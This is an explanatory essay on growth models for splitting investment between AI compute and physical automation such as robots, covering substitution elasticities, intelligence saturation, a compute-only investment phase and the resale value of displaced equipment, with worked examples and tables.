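# Allocating Capital between AI Compute and Physical Automation

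## The choice between more chips and more robots

Automation needs two kinds of equipment. *Compute capital* means the chips, servers and data centers that train and run AI systems, which do cognitive work such as writing software, answering customers and designing parts. *Physical automation* means the robots, automated machinery and factories that do physical work without human labor. A company or government with a fixed sum to spend on automation has to divide it between the two.

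Chips and robots make each other more valuable. An AI system can plan a factory in full detail, but people or machines still have to build it. A robot without competent control repeats a few fixed motions. The value of the next server therefore depends partly on how many machines are available to carry out its plans, and the value of the next robot depends on how much AI is available to direct it.

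Kording and Marinescu (2025) observe in their working paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* that models of the whole economy typically treat AI as just another form of capital. Economists can use such a model to work out how much an economy should invest, but not whether the next dollar should go to a data center or a robot factory.

### Returns, complements and substitutes

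The comparison starts from the *marginal return*, the extra output per year from one more dollar of a given kind of capital. The *net return* is the marginal return minus depreciation, the value equipment loses as it ages, adjusted for any change in the asset's price. The price adjustment matters a lot for chips because the same computing power keeps getting cheaper.

As a hypothetical example, suppose $100,000 of servers adds $60,000 of output in a year. Over that year, a tenth of the servers fail and the price of an equivalent server falls by a fifth, so the remaining servers are worth $72,000. Subtracting the $28,000 loss in value from the output leaves a net return of 32 percent. Now suppose $100,000 of robots adds only $45,000 of output. A tenth of the robots also wear out, but their price doesn't change, so the net return is 35 percent. The robots are the better purchase even though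 the servers produce more. In the simplest case, an investor who keeps moving money toward the higher net return will eventually make the two returns equal.

Depreciation combines decay, wear from use, and obsolescence. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, separates them in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), an analysis of how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Buildings and pipelines decay mostly through weather and corrosion, while machines with moving parts wear roughly in proportion to how hard they run. Much of the depreciation in official statistics is obsolescence, the loss of value when something better comes along. Obsolescence overlaps with falling prices, so subtracting both in full counts the same loss twice.

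How fast a return falls as one kind of capital piles up depends on whether the inputs are complements or substitutes. Kording and Marinescu divide production into two sectors. In Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they describe the intelligence sector as things people can do virtually, purely by processing information. The physical sector needs what they call effectors: arms, shovels, excavators, anything that changes the physical world. Total output combines the two:

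Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here P is the output of the physical sector, I is the output of the intelligence sector, and τ is the weight on physical work. The exponent ρ fixes the *elasticity of substitution*, equal to 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how readily one input replaces the other. The inputs are complements when the elasticity is below 1, so a shortage of either limits output, and substitutes when it is above 1. With equal weights and one unit of each input to start, ten times as much intelligence raises output by about 82 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and even an unlimited supply could only double it. At an elasticity of 2, the same tenfold increase multiplies output by more than four, and output can keep growing without limit as intelligence increases.

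Kording and Marinescu assume in their baseline that AI and physical work are complements. Their example is food, which takes both a cook and a recipe, and past some point a better recipe adds little. That seems right for kitchens and building sites. But they borrow the elasticity from estimates of how readily manufacturers substitute between machinery and workers, which is only a proxy for the relation between AI and physical work. Some digital and physical services are plainly substitutes, such as a video call and a flight.

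### Labor that factories can produce

In ordinary growth models capital accumulates and labor does not. A country can save more and own twice as many trucks in ten years, but it cannot order twice as many drivers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calls this the critical brake on physical production: however cheap machines become, nobody can manufacture new workers. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is in Binder's usage an AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.)

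AI could release the brake by making labor *accumulable*, which Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define as labor whose stock grows when people reinvest output. One of their models fits in two lines:

dL/dt = s·f·Y/c − δ_L·L

dK/dt = s·(1 − f)·Y − δ_K·K

L is the number of workers, human or digital, and K is the stock of all other capital. The economy saves a share s of its output Y and puts a fraction f of those savings into AI workers at a cost of c each. The two δ terms are depreciation rates. When f is higher, the economy builds more AI workers and less other capital.

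The fraction f is similar to the choice between chips and robots, but not identical. Erdil and Besiroglu's cost c covers compute and electricity, so a robot's body can only be counted as part of K. Trammell and Korinek (2023) divide capital differently in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. Some of their models split it into equipment, which people use, and robots, which replace people, with no separate category for chips. They compare the arrival of humanoid robots to a rise in population through immigration.

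### Why physical work becomes the scarce input

Until AI could do a good deal of cognitive work, the choice hardly arose, because neither kind of equipment could expand far without people. Industrial arms have had more force and precision than human arms for over half a century, as Binder notes, but they could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great expense. The alternative was to have a person control the machine. Operators have handled radioactive material this way since the late 1940s, but each remote manipulator needed its own operator. Office computers also needed people to use them. Once AI systems can do office work and direct machines, firms can get both cognitive and physical labor by buying equipment.

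AI will probably automate cognitive work before physical work. Forethought's rough note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) gives several reasons. Cognitive tasks in key fields such as AI research cover a narrower range, leave far more data behind (documents, meeting notes, screen recordings), and avoid the frictions of the real world. A laboratory that has trained a capable model can also run millions of copies at once, whereas a firm with a perfect humanoid design would need years to build millions of robots. Kording and Marinescu note that the price of AI has fallen exponentially, while the price of industrial robots has fallen more slowly and is levelling off. Cognitive work therefore becomes plentiful while physical work still depends on a limited number of people and machines, which limits output if the two kinds of work are complements.

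There is some disagreement about what limits physical automation, and the answer affects where the money should go. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* attributes the rarity of general-purpose robots to a lack of physical intuition, not a lack of hardware. The University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*, a report on the Robotics Summit in Boston in late May 2026, describes humanoids that fold laundry and mix drinks but are still far from doing many different jobs on command. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds this lag into a growth model, drawing on Moravec's observation that skills people find effortless, such as grasping and walking, are hard for machines. In its worked example, physical tasks become automated once computing power passes a much higher threshold than the one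 for cognitive tasks, so on that view more compute would relieve the shortage of physical work.

Binder expects the skill gap to close largely by itself. Remote jobs include animation and mechanical engineering, so an AI that could do every remote job would already be capable of real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and would need only a machine to operate. More training cannot fix the remaining shortage of machines. Both accounts could be right at different times, with more compute solving the problem while robots are clumsy and more factories solving it afterwards.

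### Three uses of compute

Companies can use the same servers to train better models, run models for office work, or run models that control robots. *GATE* (2025), a growth model from the research group Epoch AI, measures the total available for these uses as *effective compute*, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it.

Training widens the range of tasks that AI can do, and it involves much more than the run that produces a finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that OpenAI and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent most of their research compute budgets on other work, such as running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and training models they never released.

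AI performs tasks through inference, which means running a trained model. In GATE, each task requires a certain amount of compute to match one human worker. Dividing the compute assigned to a task by that amount gives the number of AI workers on it. More inference can also widen the range of tasks AI can do, because a model that reasons for longer can manage harder ones.

Controlling robots is also inference, but its value depends on hardware outside the data center. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, every automated worker needs compute, and one that does physical tasks also needs a robot body. A server can in principle switch from training to office work to robot control, but any compute assigned to robot control beyond what the existing robots can use earns nothing. GATE cannot represent this limit because it divides compute only between training and inference and does not distinguish manual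 from cognitive tasks.

### The industrial buildout

An *industrial buildout* is the rapid expansion of factories, machinery, energy supply and robots once machines can replace physical labor. A country that doubled its factories today would lack the people to staff them, so, as Binder observes, most investment merely replaces worn-out capital. If factories could also produce robot workers, each round of output could be reinvested in more capacity, including the capacity to make robots.

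Forethought envisions an array of machines across many factories that make parts for one another until the array as a whole can reproduce itself. No single robot would have to copy itself. Forethought's note divides the process into three stages, starting with AI systems directing human workers and ending with nanotechnology.

Binder points out that today's economy has few autonomous robots and that the machine tools needed to build more are in short supply. Before a buildout can begin, AI has to be good enough to run the machines, and there have to be enough machines to start building more. Spending on compute helps meet the first condition sooner, and spending on machine tools and robot factories helps meet the second. The starting date therefore depends on how capital is split between them as well as on the total. An economy that put everything into chips might develop capable AI early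 and then have to wait for factories to be built, while one that put everything into robots could end up with many machines that no AI can yet direct and that age while they sit unused.

### What a planner model does

Economists study the split over many years with a growth model, which consists of an equation for output, equations for how each stock of capital grows and decays, and a rule for who decides what to invest. Often the rule is a *social planner*, an imagined decision maker who chooses all investment to maximize people's welfare over time. In each period, the planner divides output between consumption and investment, and investing more means people consume less now and more later. GATE measures welfare by adding up the satisfaction that people get from consumption in every year, with later years counting for less and each extra unit of consumption adding less than the one before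 it. A computer searches for the investment path that maximizes this total. Epoch AI chose a social planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how the markets for AI work. The drawback is that GATE contains no rival companies, prices or interest rates. Its planner also counts the benefits of research that spill over to everyone, which private firms cannot collect, and so may invest more than a market would.

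*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates firms, a government, foreign owners and many separate households instead of using a planner. Models also differ in which kinds of capital they separate. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), for instance, has a single stock of artificial labour alongside physical capital.

| Model | Capital for cognitive work | Capital for physical work |
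|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Compute | All other capital in one stock, robots included |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI workers, at the cost of their compute and electricity | All other capital in one stock |
| Trammell and Korinek | No separate stock | Equipment and robots |
| Kording and Marinescu | AI capital | Physical capital of every kind |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion* | Data centers | Robot bodies, plus the equipment of about 400 industries |
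| Wossnig | AI compute, alongside cognitive workers | Robotic capital, alongside routine workers |
| *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* | Artificial labour of any kind | Physical capital |

A planner model identifies the best investment path under a given set of assumptions. A forecast predicts what people will actually do, so it must also account for how likely those assumptions are to hold. In its documentation for GATE, Epoch AI states that the model's output does not represent its own forecasts, and that the broad patterns deserve more trust than the numbers. The same caution applies to Binder's work. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on a discussion forum added that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

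## The rule for dividing investment

The point at which servers and robots earn the same net return has a simple formula. Take an asset that costs p per unit, adds M to output over the next year, and loses a fraction δ of its units to wear. After a year the investor has the output plus the surviving units, each worth the new price p′. Every dollar has therefore turned into

[M + (1 − δ)·p′] / p

and money stops moving between servers and robots when this figure is the same for both. Subtracting the original dollar and dropping a small cross term gives the shorter version:

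net return = M/p − δ + (p′ − p)/p

Here M/p is the marginal return, and δ covers physical wear only, so obsolescence enters once, through the price change in the last term.

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, imposes this condition on an economy with separate stocks of AI capital and physical capital. Investment funds own both and rent them to firms, so a gap in expected returns cannot last. Yango sets depreciation at 12 percent for AI capital and 8 percent for physical capital, reasoning that AI equipment and software become obsolete faster. If prices are steady, AI capital then has to earn four percentage points more before depreciation, and the model's long-run solution has exactly that gap. The size of the gap is hard to take literally because the depreciation rates are typical of a single year, while a period in the model is roughly a generation, with people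 working for one period and retired in the next.

For real chips the gap is probably much wider. Kording and Marinescu estimate that the price of computing falls by about half every two years, or 29 percent a year. Suppose investors want a net return of 10 percent, and a tenth of all equipment fails each year. Robots with a stable price must then add 20 cents of output a year for each dollar invested, while servers must add 46 cents. But robots get cheaper too. Kording and Marinescu cite a 2021 publication in which the average industrial robot's price falls from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, with the last years forecast. That is a fall of about 5 percent a year, which raises the output required from robots to 25 cents. Servers can still be the better purchase, but only if they earn back their price quickly.

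The price of having AI do a given task has fallen even faster, halving about every six months according to Kording and Marinescu. Part of that fall comes from better software, which generally runs on old servers as well as new ones, so not all of it is a loss to a server's owner.

Expanding a stock quickly also brings an extra expense, called an *adjustment cost*. Yango's model includes one for each stock, and GATE has adjustment and depreciation parameters.

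Returns on the two assets need to be equal only if investors are buying both. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models with equipment and robots, firms at first build no robots. If capital earns a third of income, robots become worthwhile once equipment per worker exceeds half the price of a robot that can do one worker's job. If that robot costs $200,000, the threshold is $100,000 of equipment per worker, below which another dollar earns more invested in equipment than in robots.

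### A fixed share for AI workers

Erdil and Besiroglu get a much simpler rule from their economy of AI workers and other capital. Output is

Y = A·L^α·K^(1−α)

where A is productivity and α measures how strongly output responds to labor: 1 percent more workers raises output by α percent. The stocks grow according to the two investment equations given earlier, with a share s of output saved and a fraction f of savings spent on AI workers at a cost of c each. In the long run L and K grow at the same rate. If both depreciate at the rate δ, that growth rate simplifies to

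g = s·A·c^(−α)·f^α·(1 − f)^(1−α) − δ

The split affects growth only through the term f^α·(1 − f)^(1−α), where f is the share of investment that goes to AI workers. This term peaks at f = α. Erdil and Besiroglu set α at 0.7, so growth is fastest when 70 cents of each invested dollar goes to AI workers and 30 cents to everything else.

The rule f = α is a special case of equal returns. AI workers earn αY in total and other capital earns (1 − α)Y, so a dollar invested in either earns the same when the values of the two stocks are in the ratio α to 1 − α. If AI workers wear out faster than other capital, f = α still gives the fastest long-run growth, but their stock ends up relatively smaller because more of the spending on them goes to replacements. The rule then only approximately equalizes net returns, because it maximizes growth at a fixed saving rate.

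Missing the target split reduces growth only modestly. An even split gives 92 percent of the maximum growth rate before depreciation, and putting 90 percent of investment into AI workers gives 86 percent. The cost of an AI worker matters far more. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate it at $15,000, based on hardware prices and the computing power of the human brain. At that cost, an economy that saves a fifth of its output grows at about 30 percent a year before depreciation. At $50,000, the same formula gives 13 percent.

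The derivation holds productivity, the saving rate and the cost of an AI worker constant. It also assumes that an AI worker can do whatever a human worker does, even though c excludes the price of a robot body, which Erdil and Besiroglu list as an open question. The constant saving rate is also doubtful. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, workers, capital owners and owners of artificial labour can save different fractions of their income, so a shift toward AI workers changes how much is available to invest.

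The most restrictive assumption for dividing money between chips and robots is that the production function fixes the elasticity of substitution between L and K at 1. If AI workers become ten times cheaper, the economy buys ten times as many and spends the same share on them, so better software never changes f.

### When better software favors robots

Letting the elasticity vary changes that result. Suppose output depends equally on cognitive and physical work:

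Y = [½(e·K_C)^ρ + ½K_R^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K_C is the value of compute capital, K_R is the value of robots, and e is the efficiency of the software, so e·K_C is effective compute. As before, the elasticity σ equals 1/(1 − ρ). Economists call this a CES function, for constant elasticity of substitution. If both assets depreciate equally and their prices hold steady, equal net returns require equal marginal products:

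e^ρ·K_C^(ρ−1) = K_R^(ρ−1)

which rearranges to

K_C/K_R = e^(σ−1)

When e = 1, the best split is half and half. The table shows what happens when software becomes ten or a hundred times more efficient.

| Elasticity σ | Compute per dollar of robots, e = 10 | Compute's share of the total | Compute per dollar of robots, e = 100 | Compute's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.32 | 24% | $0.10 | 9% |
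| 0.6 | $0.40 | 28% | $0.16 | 14% |
| 0.9 | $0.79 | 44% | $0.63 | 39% |
| 1 | $1.00 | 50% | $1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | $10.00 | 91% | $100.00 | 99% |

Better software therefore shifts investment toward robots if cognitive and physical work are complements, and toward chips if they are substitutes. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real economy. The weights are equal for simplicity. The formula gives the best final stocks of chips and robots, not how much of each to buy this year.

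In the complements case, better software reduces spending on compute but increases the amount of cognitive work done. With a budget of $2 million, a tenfold gain in software and an elasticity of 0.5, spending on compute falls from $1 million to $480,000, yet cognitive work rises almost fivefold because each server does ten times as much. Physical work rises by half, and output is 27 percent higher than if the investor had kept the even split. In the limiting case of fixed proportions, where σ is zero, a tenfold gain in software would cut the compute needed per robot to a tenth.

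Obsolescence pulls in one direction whatever the elasticity. If u_C and u_R are the returns that compute and robots must earn before depreciation and price changes, the ratio becomes

K_C/K_R = e^(σ−1)·(u_R/u_C)^σ

With the earlier hurdles of 46 cents for servers and 20 cents for robots with a stable price, compute per dollar of robots falls from $0.32 to $0.21 when σ is 0.5, and from $10 to $1.90 when σ is 2. A past cut in the price of computing hardware works like better software because each dollar buys more computing, but an expected cut is a reason to hold less of that hardware.

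### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu build a fuller model around the complements case. Their top-level equation, which combines physical output P and intelligence output I, appears in the previous section. Underneath it, each sector has its own capital and workers:

P = [α_P·K_P^ρ_P + (1 − α_P)·L_P^ρ_P]^(1/ρ_P)

I = [α_I^(1−ρ_I)·K_I^ρ_I + (1 − α_I)^(1−ρ_I)·L_I^ρ_I]^(θ/ρ_I)

K_P is physical capital, and K_I is AI capital, defined as effective compute. L_P and L_I are the workers in the physical and intelligence sectors, and people move to whichever sector pays more. The weight α_P sets the importance of machinery in physical work, while ρ_P and ρ_I determine how easily capital replaces workers in each sector. In the intelligence sector, α_I is the fraction of tasks that AI performs. Automating another task raises α_I, while adding servers to tasks that AI already does raises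 K_I. The exponent θ is at most 1, so doubling the inputs at most doubles intelligence.

Once AI performs every intelligence task, all the workers are in the physical sector and output becomes

Y = [τ·P^ρ + (1 − τ)·K_I^(θρ)]^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, the AI term shrinks toward zero as K_I grows, and output approaches a ceiling of τ^(1/ρ)·P. Kording and Marinescu call this *intelligence saturation*. Additional AI raises output by less and less, until only more physical output can raise the total.

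With Kording and Marinescu's baseline values, output at full automation of intelligence tasks is about 4.4 in the model's units and the ceiling is about 13.9, so unlimited AI could still triple output. Reaching 90 percent of the ceiling would take about 84 times as much AI capital. In their fast scenario, where AI capital doubles every six months, that takes a little over three years.

With the same values, the investment decision changes over those three years. At the start, 1 percent more AI capital raises output by 0.51 percent, and 1 percent more physical capital raises it by 0.30 percent. By the end, the figures are 0.06 percent and 0.61 percent. If both kinds of capital cost the same to hold, their returns per dollar are equal at the start when AI capital is worth 1.7 times as much as physical capital, and at the end when it is worth about a tenth as much.

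Kording and Marinescu don't calculate this split, because they fix the physical capital stock in advance. They expect that if investors could choose the stock, they would build more as workers crowded into the physical sector and raised the return on machinery there. In the equations, compute has diminishing returns when nothing else grows, which is a reason to invest the next dollar elsewhere. Kording and Marinescu present this saturation as an argument against a *singularity*, a runaway acceleration of growth driven by AI, but the ceiling is proportional to P and rises if people can build more physical capacity.

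The model is less helpful on robots, even though how far physical capacity can grow depends on them. K_P covers all physical capital, and Kording and Marinescu assume that firms cannot profitably replace human labor in the physical sector. They suggest relabelling the sectors as a human domain and a machine domain if robots took over many physical jobs. That would preserve the equations but put chips and robots in the same domain, so the model would no longer include a choice between them.

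### How substitutable are cognitive and physical work?

Kording and Marinescu say that nobody has measured this elasticity directly. As a proxy, they use 0.6, the middle of Oberfield and Raval's range for US manufacturing, and they also try 0.5, 0.9 and, in one scenario, 1.33.

Yango collects other estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor: a survey centered on 0.4 to 0.6, Oberfield and Raval's 0.5 to 0.7, and about 1.3 from research on workers' falling share of income. Most are below 1, which suggests that capital and labor are complements. But *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of AI in developing economies, notes that these estimates are for traditional capital, not AI.

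Models also divide the inputs differently. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) likewise treats physical action and cognitive input as complements, but counts compute and robots together as physical capital. An elasticity estimated for that division could not determine how to split money between compute and robots.

Kording and Marinescu offer indirect evidence for saturation. Information technology added at most one percentage point to annual growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, even though computing became far cheaper. In a Danish study, workers who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time. American users interviewed in 2024 reported saving 5.4 percent, or 1.4 percent across the whole workforce. A shortage of physical inputs could explain these results, but slow adoption and weak early models would explain them just as well, and AI systems can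 do far more now than in 2024. An elasticity somewhat below 1 is a reasonable working assumption for the economy as a whole, though the evidence for it is thin.

### Training can widen the range of tasks

A good objection to the e^(σ−1) formula is that it treats better software only as a way to get more of the same cognitive work from each server. Training also widens the range of tasks AI can do, perhaps including physical ones.

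Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the two kinds of progress in a model of AI research. Efficiency is the research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Human researchers perform the remaining tasks, and the tasks are complements. If m is the share AI can do and L is the number of human researchers, then even unlimited compute cannot raise research capacity above

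L·(1 − m)^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, which puts the limit at about 6 times the human workforce when AI can do half the tasks and 35 times when it can do three quarters. Efficiency gains alone eventually reach this limit. Capability gains alone fail too, because they spread a fixed amount of compute over more tasks.

Capability has probably improved faster than efficiency. Tadepalli measures capability by the length of the software and research tasks that AI models can complete, and estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles that length 3.45 times. The equivalent figure for efficiency is 1.07. Both estimates are very uncertain (0.60 to 8.22 for capability, 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency), and progress on computer tasks is weak evidence about what robots will learn to do.

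The argument can reverse the result when applied to robots. Suppose better models multiply each robot's useful work by v and make cognitive work e times more efficient. The best ratio of compute to robots becomes (e/v)^(σ−1). If both improve tenfold, the best split is even again. If only the robots improve tenfold and σ is 0.5, the investor should hold $3.20 of compute for every dollar of robots, because cognitive work is now the scarcer input.

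Even this version covers only the compute that runs models. Training is a separate expense, and one successful training run can improve every robot that uses the resulting model, so its value grows with the number of robots in service. Tadepalli's model also includes only the compute that runs automated researchers, and Tadepalli leaves the division between training and other uses to future work. The case for moving money into robots as software improves is therefore strongest when models can already operate the robots well.

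### How one stock crowds out the other

So far, dividing investment has meant choosing the best proportions. In practice, money for one stock often has to come out of the other, and Yango models this trade-off over time. AI capital in this model includes more than compute. Yango treats it as a separate stock partly because of the growth in industrial robots, so some robots may count as AI capital, with ordinary machinery and buildings in the other stock.

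Yango simulates a small, temporary rise in the productivity of AI capital. The return on AI capital immediately rises by about 0.43 percent, more than the return on physical capital, so savers shift money into it. Since total saving cannot change much in the short run, physical capital shrinks. As physical capital becomes scarcer, its return rises, while the advantage of AI capital fades as more of it accumulates, so physical investment recovers.

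Better AI draws investment away from physical capital here, the opposite of its effect in the complements example, because AI can replace human labor and an investor cannot increase the supply of workers. Yango sets the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and workers at 2, so more productive AI takes over work from people. The elasticity between physical capital and the combined work of people and AI is 1.

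Yango also breaks down the effect of AI capital on growth. Write k for physical capital, a for AI capital, z for their sum, C for consumption and g for the growth rate of z. Then

∂g/∂a = (1/z)·[∂Y/∂a − ∂C/∂a − (δ_k + g)·∂k/∂a − (δ_a + g)]

The first term in the brackets is the extra output from another unit of AI capital. The second is the part of that output that people consume instead of investing. The last two, which Yango calls dilution, are the extra investment a larger stock needs to replace what wears out and to keep growing at the same rate. With 2 percent growth and Yango's depreciation rates, an extra dollar of AI capital takes 14 cents of investment a year to sustain, and an extra dollar of physical capital takes 10 cents.

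Yango's result assumes that physical capital grows along with AI capital, so both dilution terms slow growth. In the simulation, physical capital falls at first, so its dilution term changes sign and there is less physical capital to maintain. In the extreme case, an investor sells a dollar of physical capital to buy a dollar of AI capital. Total capital stays the same, but annual upkeep rises by four cents. If consumption doesn't change, the swap speeds up growth only when the AI equipment produces at least four cents more per year than the machinery it replaced.

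## Why investment may go only to compute at first

An investor should end up with equal net returns across types of capital, but getting there takes time, and investment can be uneven along the way. When a new kind of equipment first becomes useful, so little of it exists that its return can be many times that of ordinary capital. For a while, all investment should go to the new equipment, including money that would normally replace worn-out machinery.

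Korinek and Suh (2024) make this argument in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, as an extension of their growth model. The main model divides human work into many small tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine needs to do them. People can do all the tasks, but capital can do only those that are already automatable. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 in the simulations.

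In the main model, any capital can do any automatable task, so when a new task becomes automatable, firms spread their existing equipment over one more task and output rises at once. In the extension, capital is *task-specific*, meaning it can do only the task it was built for, and nobody can buy it until that task becomes automatable. Korinek and Suh count robots, power plants and factories as capital along with compute, without modeling robots separately. They interpret the equipment for the newest tasks as compute.

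### Wages and returns as compute accumulates

Suppose a technical advance makes a whole block of tasks automatable at once. Korinek and Suh suggest that the rapid rise of large language models may be an example. The block starts with no compute, so people go on doing the work until compute arrives. What happens next depends on two thresholds, both measured as compute per newly automated task:

k₁ = L/(1 − Φ_new)

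k₂ = K/Φ_old

L is the number of workers and K is the stock of traditional capital. Φ_old and Φ_new are the shares of tasks that machines can do before and after the advance. So k₁ is the number of workers per human-only task once everyone has left the new block, and k₂ is the amount of traditional capital per older automated task.

Below k₁, all investment goes to compute. Compute and people both perform tasks in the block, and another unit of compute earns the same as another worker. As compute displaces workers, they crowd into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages and the return on compute with them. The return on traditional capital rises because the tasks it complements are done in larger quantities.

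Between k₁ and k₂, nobody works in the block any more. Extra compute makes human work scarcer relative to everything else, so wages recover. The return on traditional capital keeps rising while the return on compute drops steeply, but compute still has the highest return, so it continues to receive all investment.

At k₂ the two returns are equal. From then on, investors spread their money across all types of capital in proportion, the common return falls as capital accumulates, and wages continue to rise.

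Korinek and Suh give no numbers for this extension, but the baseline values from their simulations show the rough magnitudes. They set L at 1, K at 4.6, productivity at 0.5 and the share of tasks already automated at 60.8 percent. If a further 10 percent of tasks become automatable overnight, the model's equations give these results, with labor and traditional capital held constant:

| Total compute | Wage | Return on compute | Return on traditional capital |
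|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.34 (threshold k₁) | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.23 |
| 0.76 (threshold k₂) | 1.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Compute starts with a return almost nine times that of traditional capital, but the economy needs little of it. At k₂, the stock of compute is only 16 percent of the stock of traditional capital, because there are 16 percent as many new tasks as old automated ones. All capital in the simulations depreciates at 10 percent a year. If the economy invests a tenth of its original capital stock each year, all of it in compute, and lets the old equipment wear out, the two returns become equal after about a year and a half.

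The ninefold gap depends on units chosen for convenience. One unit of capital costs one unit of output and replaces one worker, so the equipment to replace a worker costs a little less than half a year's output per worker. If it cost nine times as much, there would be no rush into compute.

The size of the block also matters. With these values, if more than about 26 percent of all tasks became automatable at once, wages would not recover between k₁ and k₂. Workers would become so plentiful that wages would fall to the return on capital before everyone had left the block.

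### Automation has to be sudden

Korinek and Suh note that if automation is slow and steady, task-specific capital makes no difference, because investors can equip each new task as it is automated. In their baseline, capital wears out at 10 percent a year, and owners can't shrink the old stock any faster. If total capital is constant, investment can therefore keep up as long as the number of automated tasks grows by no more than roughly 10 percent a year, or about 6 percent of all tasks.

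In their main scenario for artificial general intelligence, AI automates the remaining tasks over 20 years, or about 2 percent of all tasks a year. That pace would not produce a compute-only phase. In their aggressive scenario, automation takes five years, or almost 8 percent of all tasks a year. That would produce a compute-only phase unless total capital were growing by about 3 percent a year or more.

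### How long the phase lasts

A simpler economy shows what determines the length. Let output be

Y = A·C^0.3·K^0.4

where C is compute, K is all other capital, and A is a constant that covers labor and everything else. The marginal return on compute is 0.3·Y/C and the marginal return on other capital is 0.4·Y/K, so the first is 0.75·K/C times the second. If the economy starts with C = 1 and K = 100, compute earns 75 times as much.

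With equal depreciation and steady prices, all investment should go to compute until C reaches 75. If the economy invests 10 units a year, and depreciation and growth are left out, that takes 74/10 = 7.4 years. In general, with exponents a and b, a starting stock C₀ and annual investment I, the phase lasts

T = [(a/b)·K − C₀]/I

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Compute at the end of the phase | Length in years |
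|---|---|---|
| Original example | 75 | 7.4 |
| Investment of 20 units a year | 75 | 3.7 |
| Exponent on compute of 0.1 | 25 | 2.4 |
| Both stocks wear out at 10 percent a year | 43 | 5.5 |
| Investment stays a constant share of output | 75 | 2.8 |

A smaller exponent shortens the phase because compute matters less to output, so the economy needs less of it. Depreciation also shortens the phase. While all investment goes to compute, nobody replaces other capital as it wears out, so it becomes scarcer and its return rises to meet the return on compute. Growth shortens the phase too, because the added compute more than triples output, and with it the amount available to invest.

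The initial gap in returns has almost no effect on how long investment goes only to compute. Starting with 0.1 units of compute would raise the gap from 75 to 750 but lengthen this period by only about a month. A very high return on the first servers is therefore weak evidence that the period will be long.

Falling chip prices also lower the target. In the earlier example of a 10 percent net return, servers must earn 46 cents a year per dollar and other capital 20 cents, so investors should stop favoring compute when C reaches about 33.

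In this example, only compute can do the tasks assigned to it, so its return rises without limit as the stock of compute approaches zero. In Korinek and Suh's model, people can do the work until there is enough compute, so the wage caps the initial return. That cap is more realistic for tasks people already do. The simpler formula, which has no cap, may be more accurate for work people could never do at scale, such as searching billions of molecules.

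Both calculations assume that suppliers can deliver any amount of new equipment at the same price. Suppose chipmakers can deliver only 5 units a year, so the other 5 units of investment go to other capital. Investment would no longer go only to compute, but with 10 percent depreciation, compute would stay scarce enough to earn more than other capital for about 19 years instead of 5.5. Korinek and Suh list adjustment costs among the next things to add to their model. *GATE* already includes them and still has an early surge of compute investment.

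### What owners can convert

The compute-only phase exists only because owners of other capital cannot turn it into compute. If they could, an investor with 1 unit of compute and 100 units of other capital would convert 42 of those units on the first day, making the returns on both equal.

Bertola and Caballero give the general rule for irreversible investment. When the future is known, a firm's capital earns the return needed to justify its purchase only while the firm is buying. Once the firm stops buying, the return can fall below that level and stay there, because the firm cannot sell the excess. Traditional capital is in this position during the compute-only phase.

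Real equipment is only partly convertible to other uses. Ramey and Shapiro (2001), in *Displaced Capital*, tracked the equipment from three large aerospace plants in southern California that wound down in the 1990s. On average, it was worth 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost. Even machine tools, which usually resell well, sold for less than 40 cents. Buyers came from many industries, but aerospace companies bought a quarter of the equipment, about 30 times their share of ordinary equipment purchases.

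The pattern extends beyond aerospace. In *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, Kermani and Ma (2022) collected liquidation estimates from American bankruptcy filings between 2000 and 2018 and found that plant and equipment would recover 35 percent of its book value in the average industry. Recovery was lower for assets that were hard to move, customized or short-lived. They estimate that equipment with none of these drawbacks would recover about its full value.

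If other capital can be converted to compute at only 28 cents on the dollar, conversion is profitable only at the very start. Suppose other capital earns 10 percent a year and compute earns 75 times as much. An owner who sells a dollar of machinery loses 72 cents immediately, but the remaining 28 cents, invested in compute, earns $2.10 a year instead of the machinery's 10 cents. The extra income makes up the loss in a little over four months. Once compute earns only ten times as much as other capital, recovering the loss would take four years, even if the return stopped falling.

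These resale prices also overstate how well the whole economy can turn existing equipment into compute. A company can sell its lathes and buy servers, but somebody else then owns the lathes, and the economy has no more compute than before. To get more, it has to convert the plants that make equipment.

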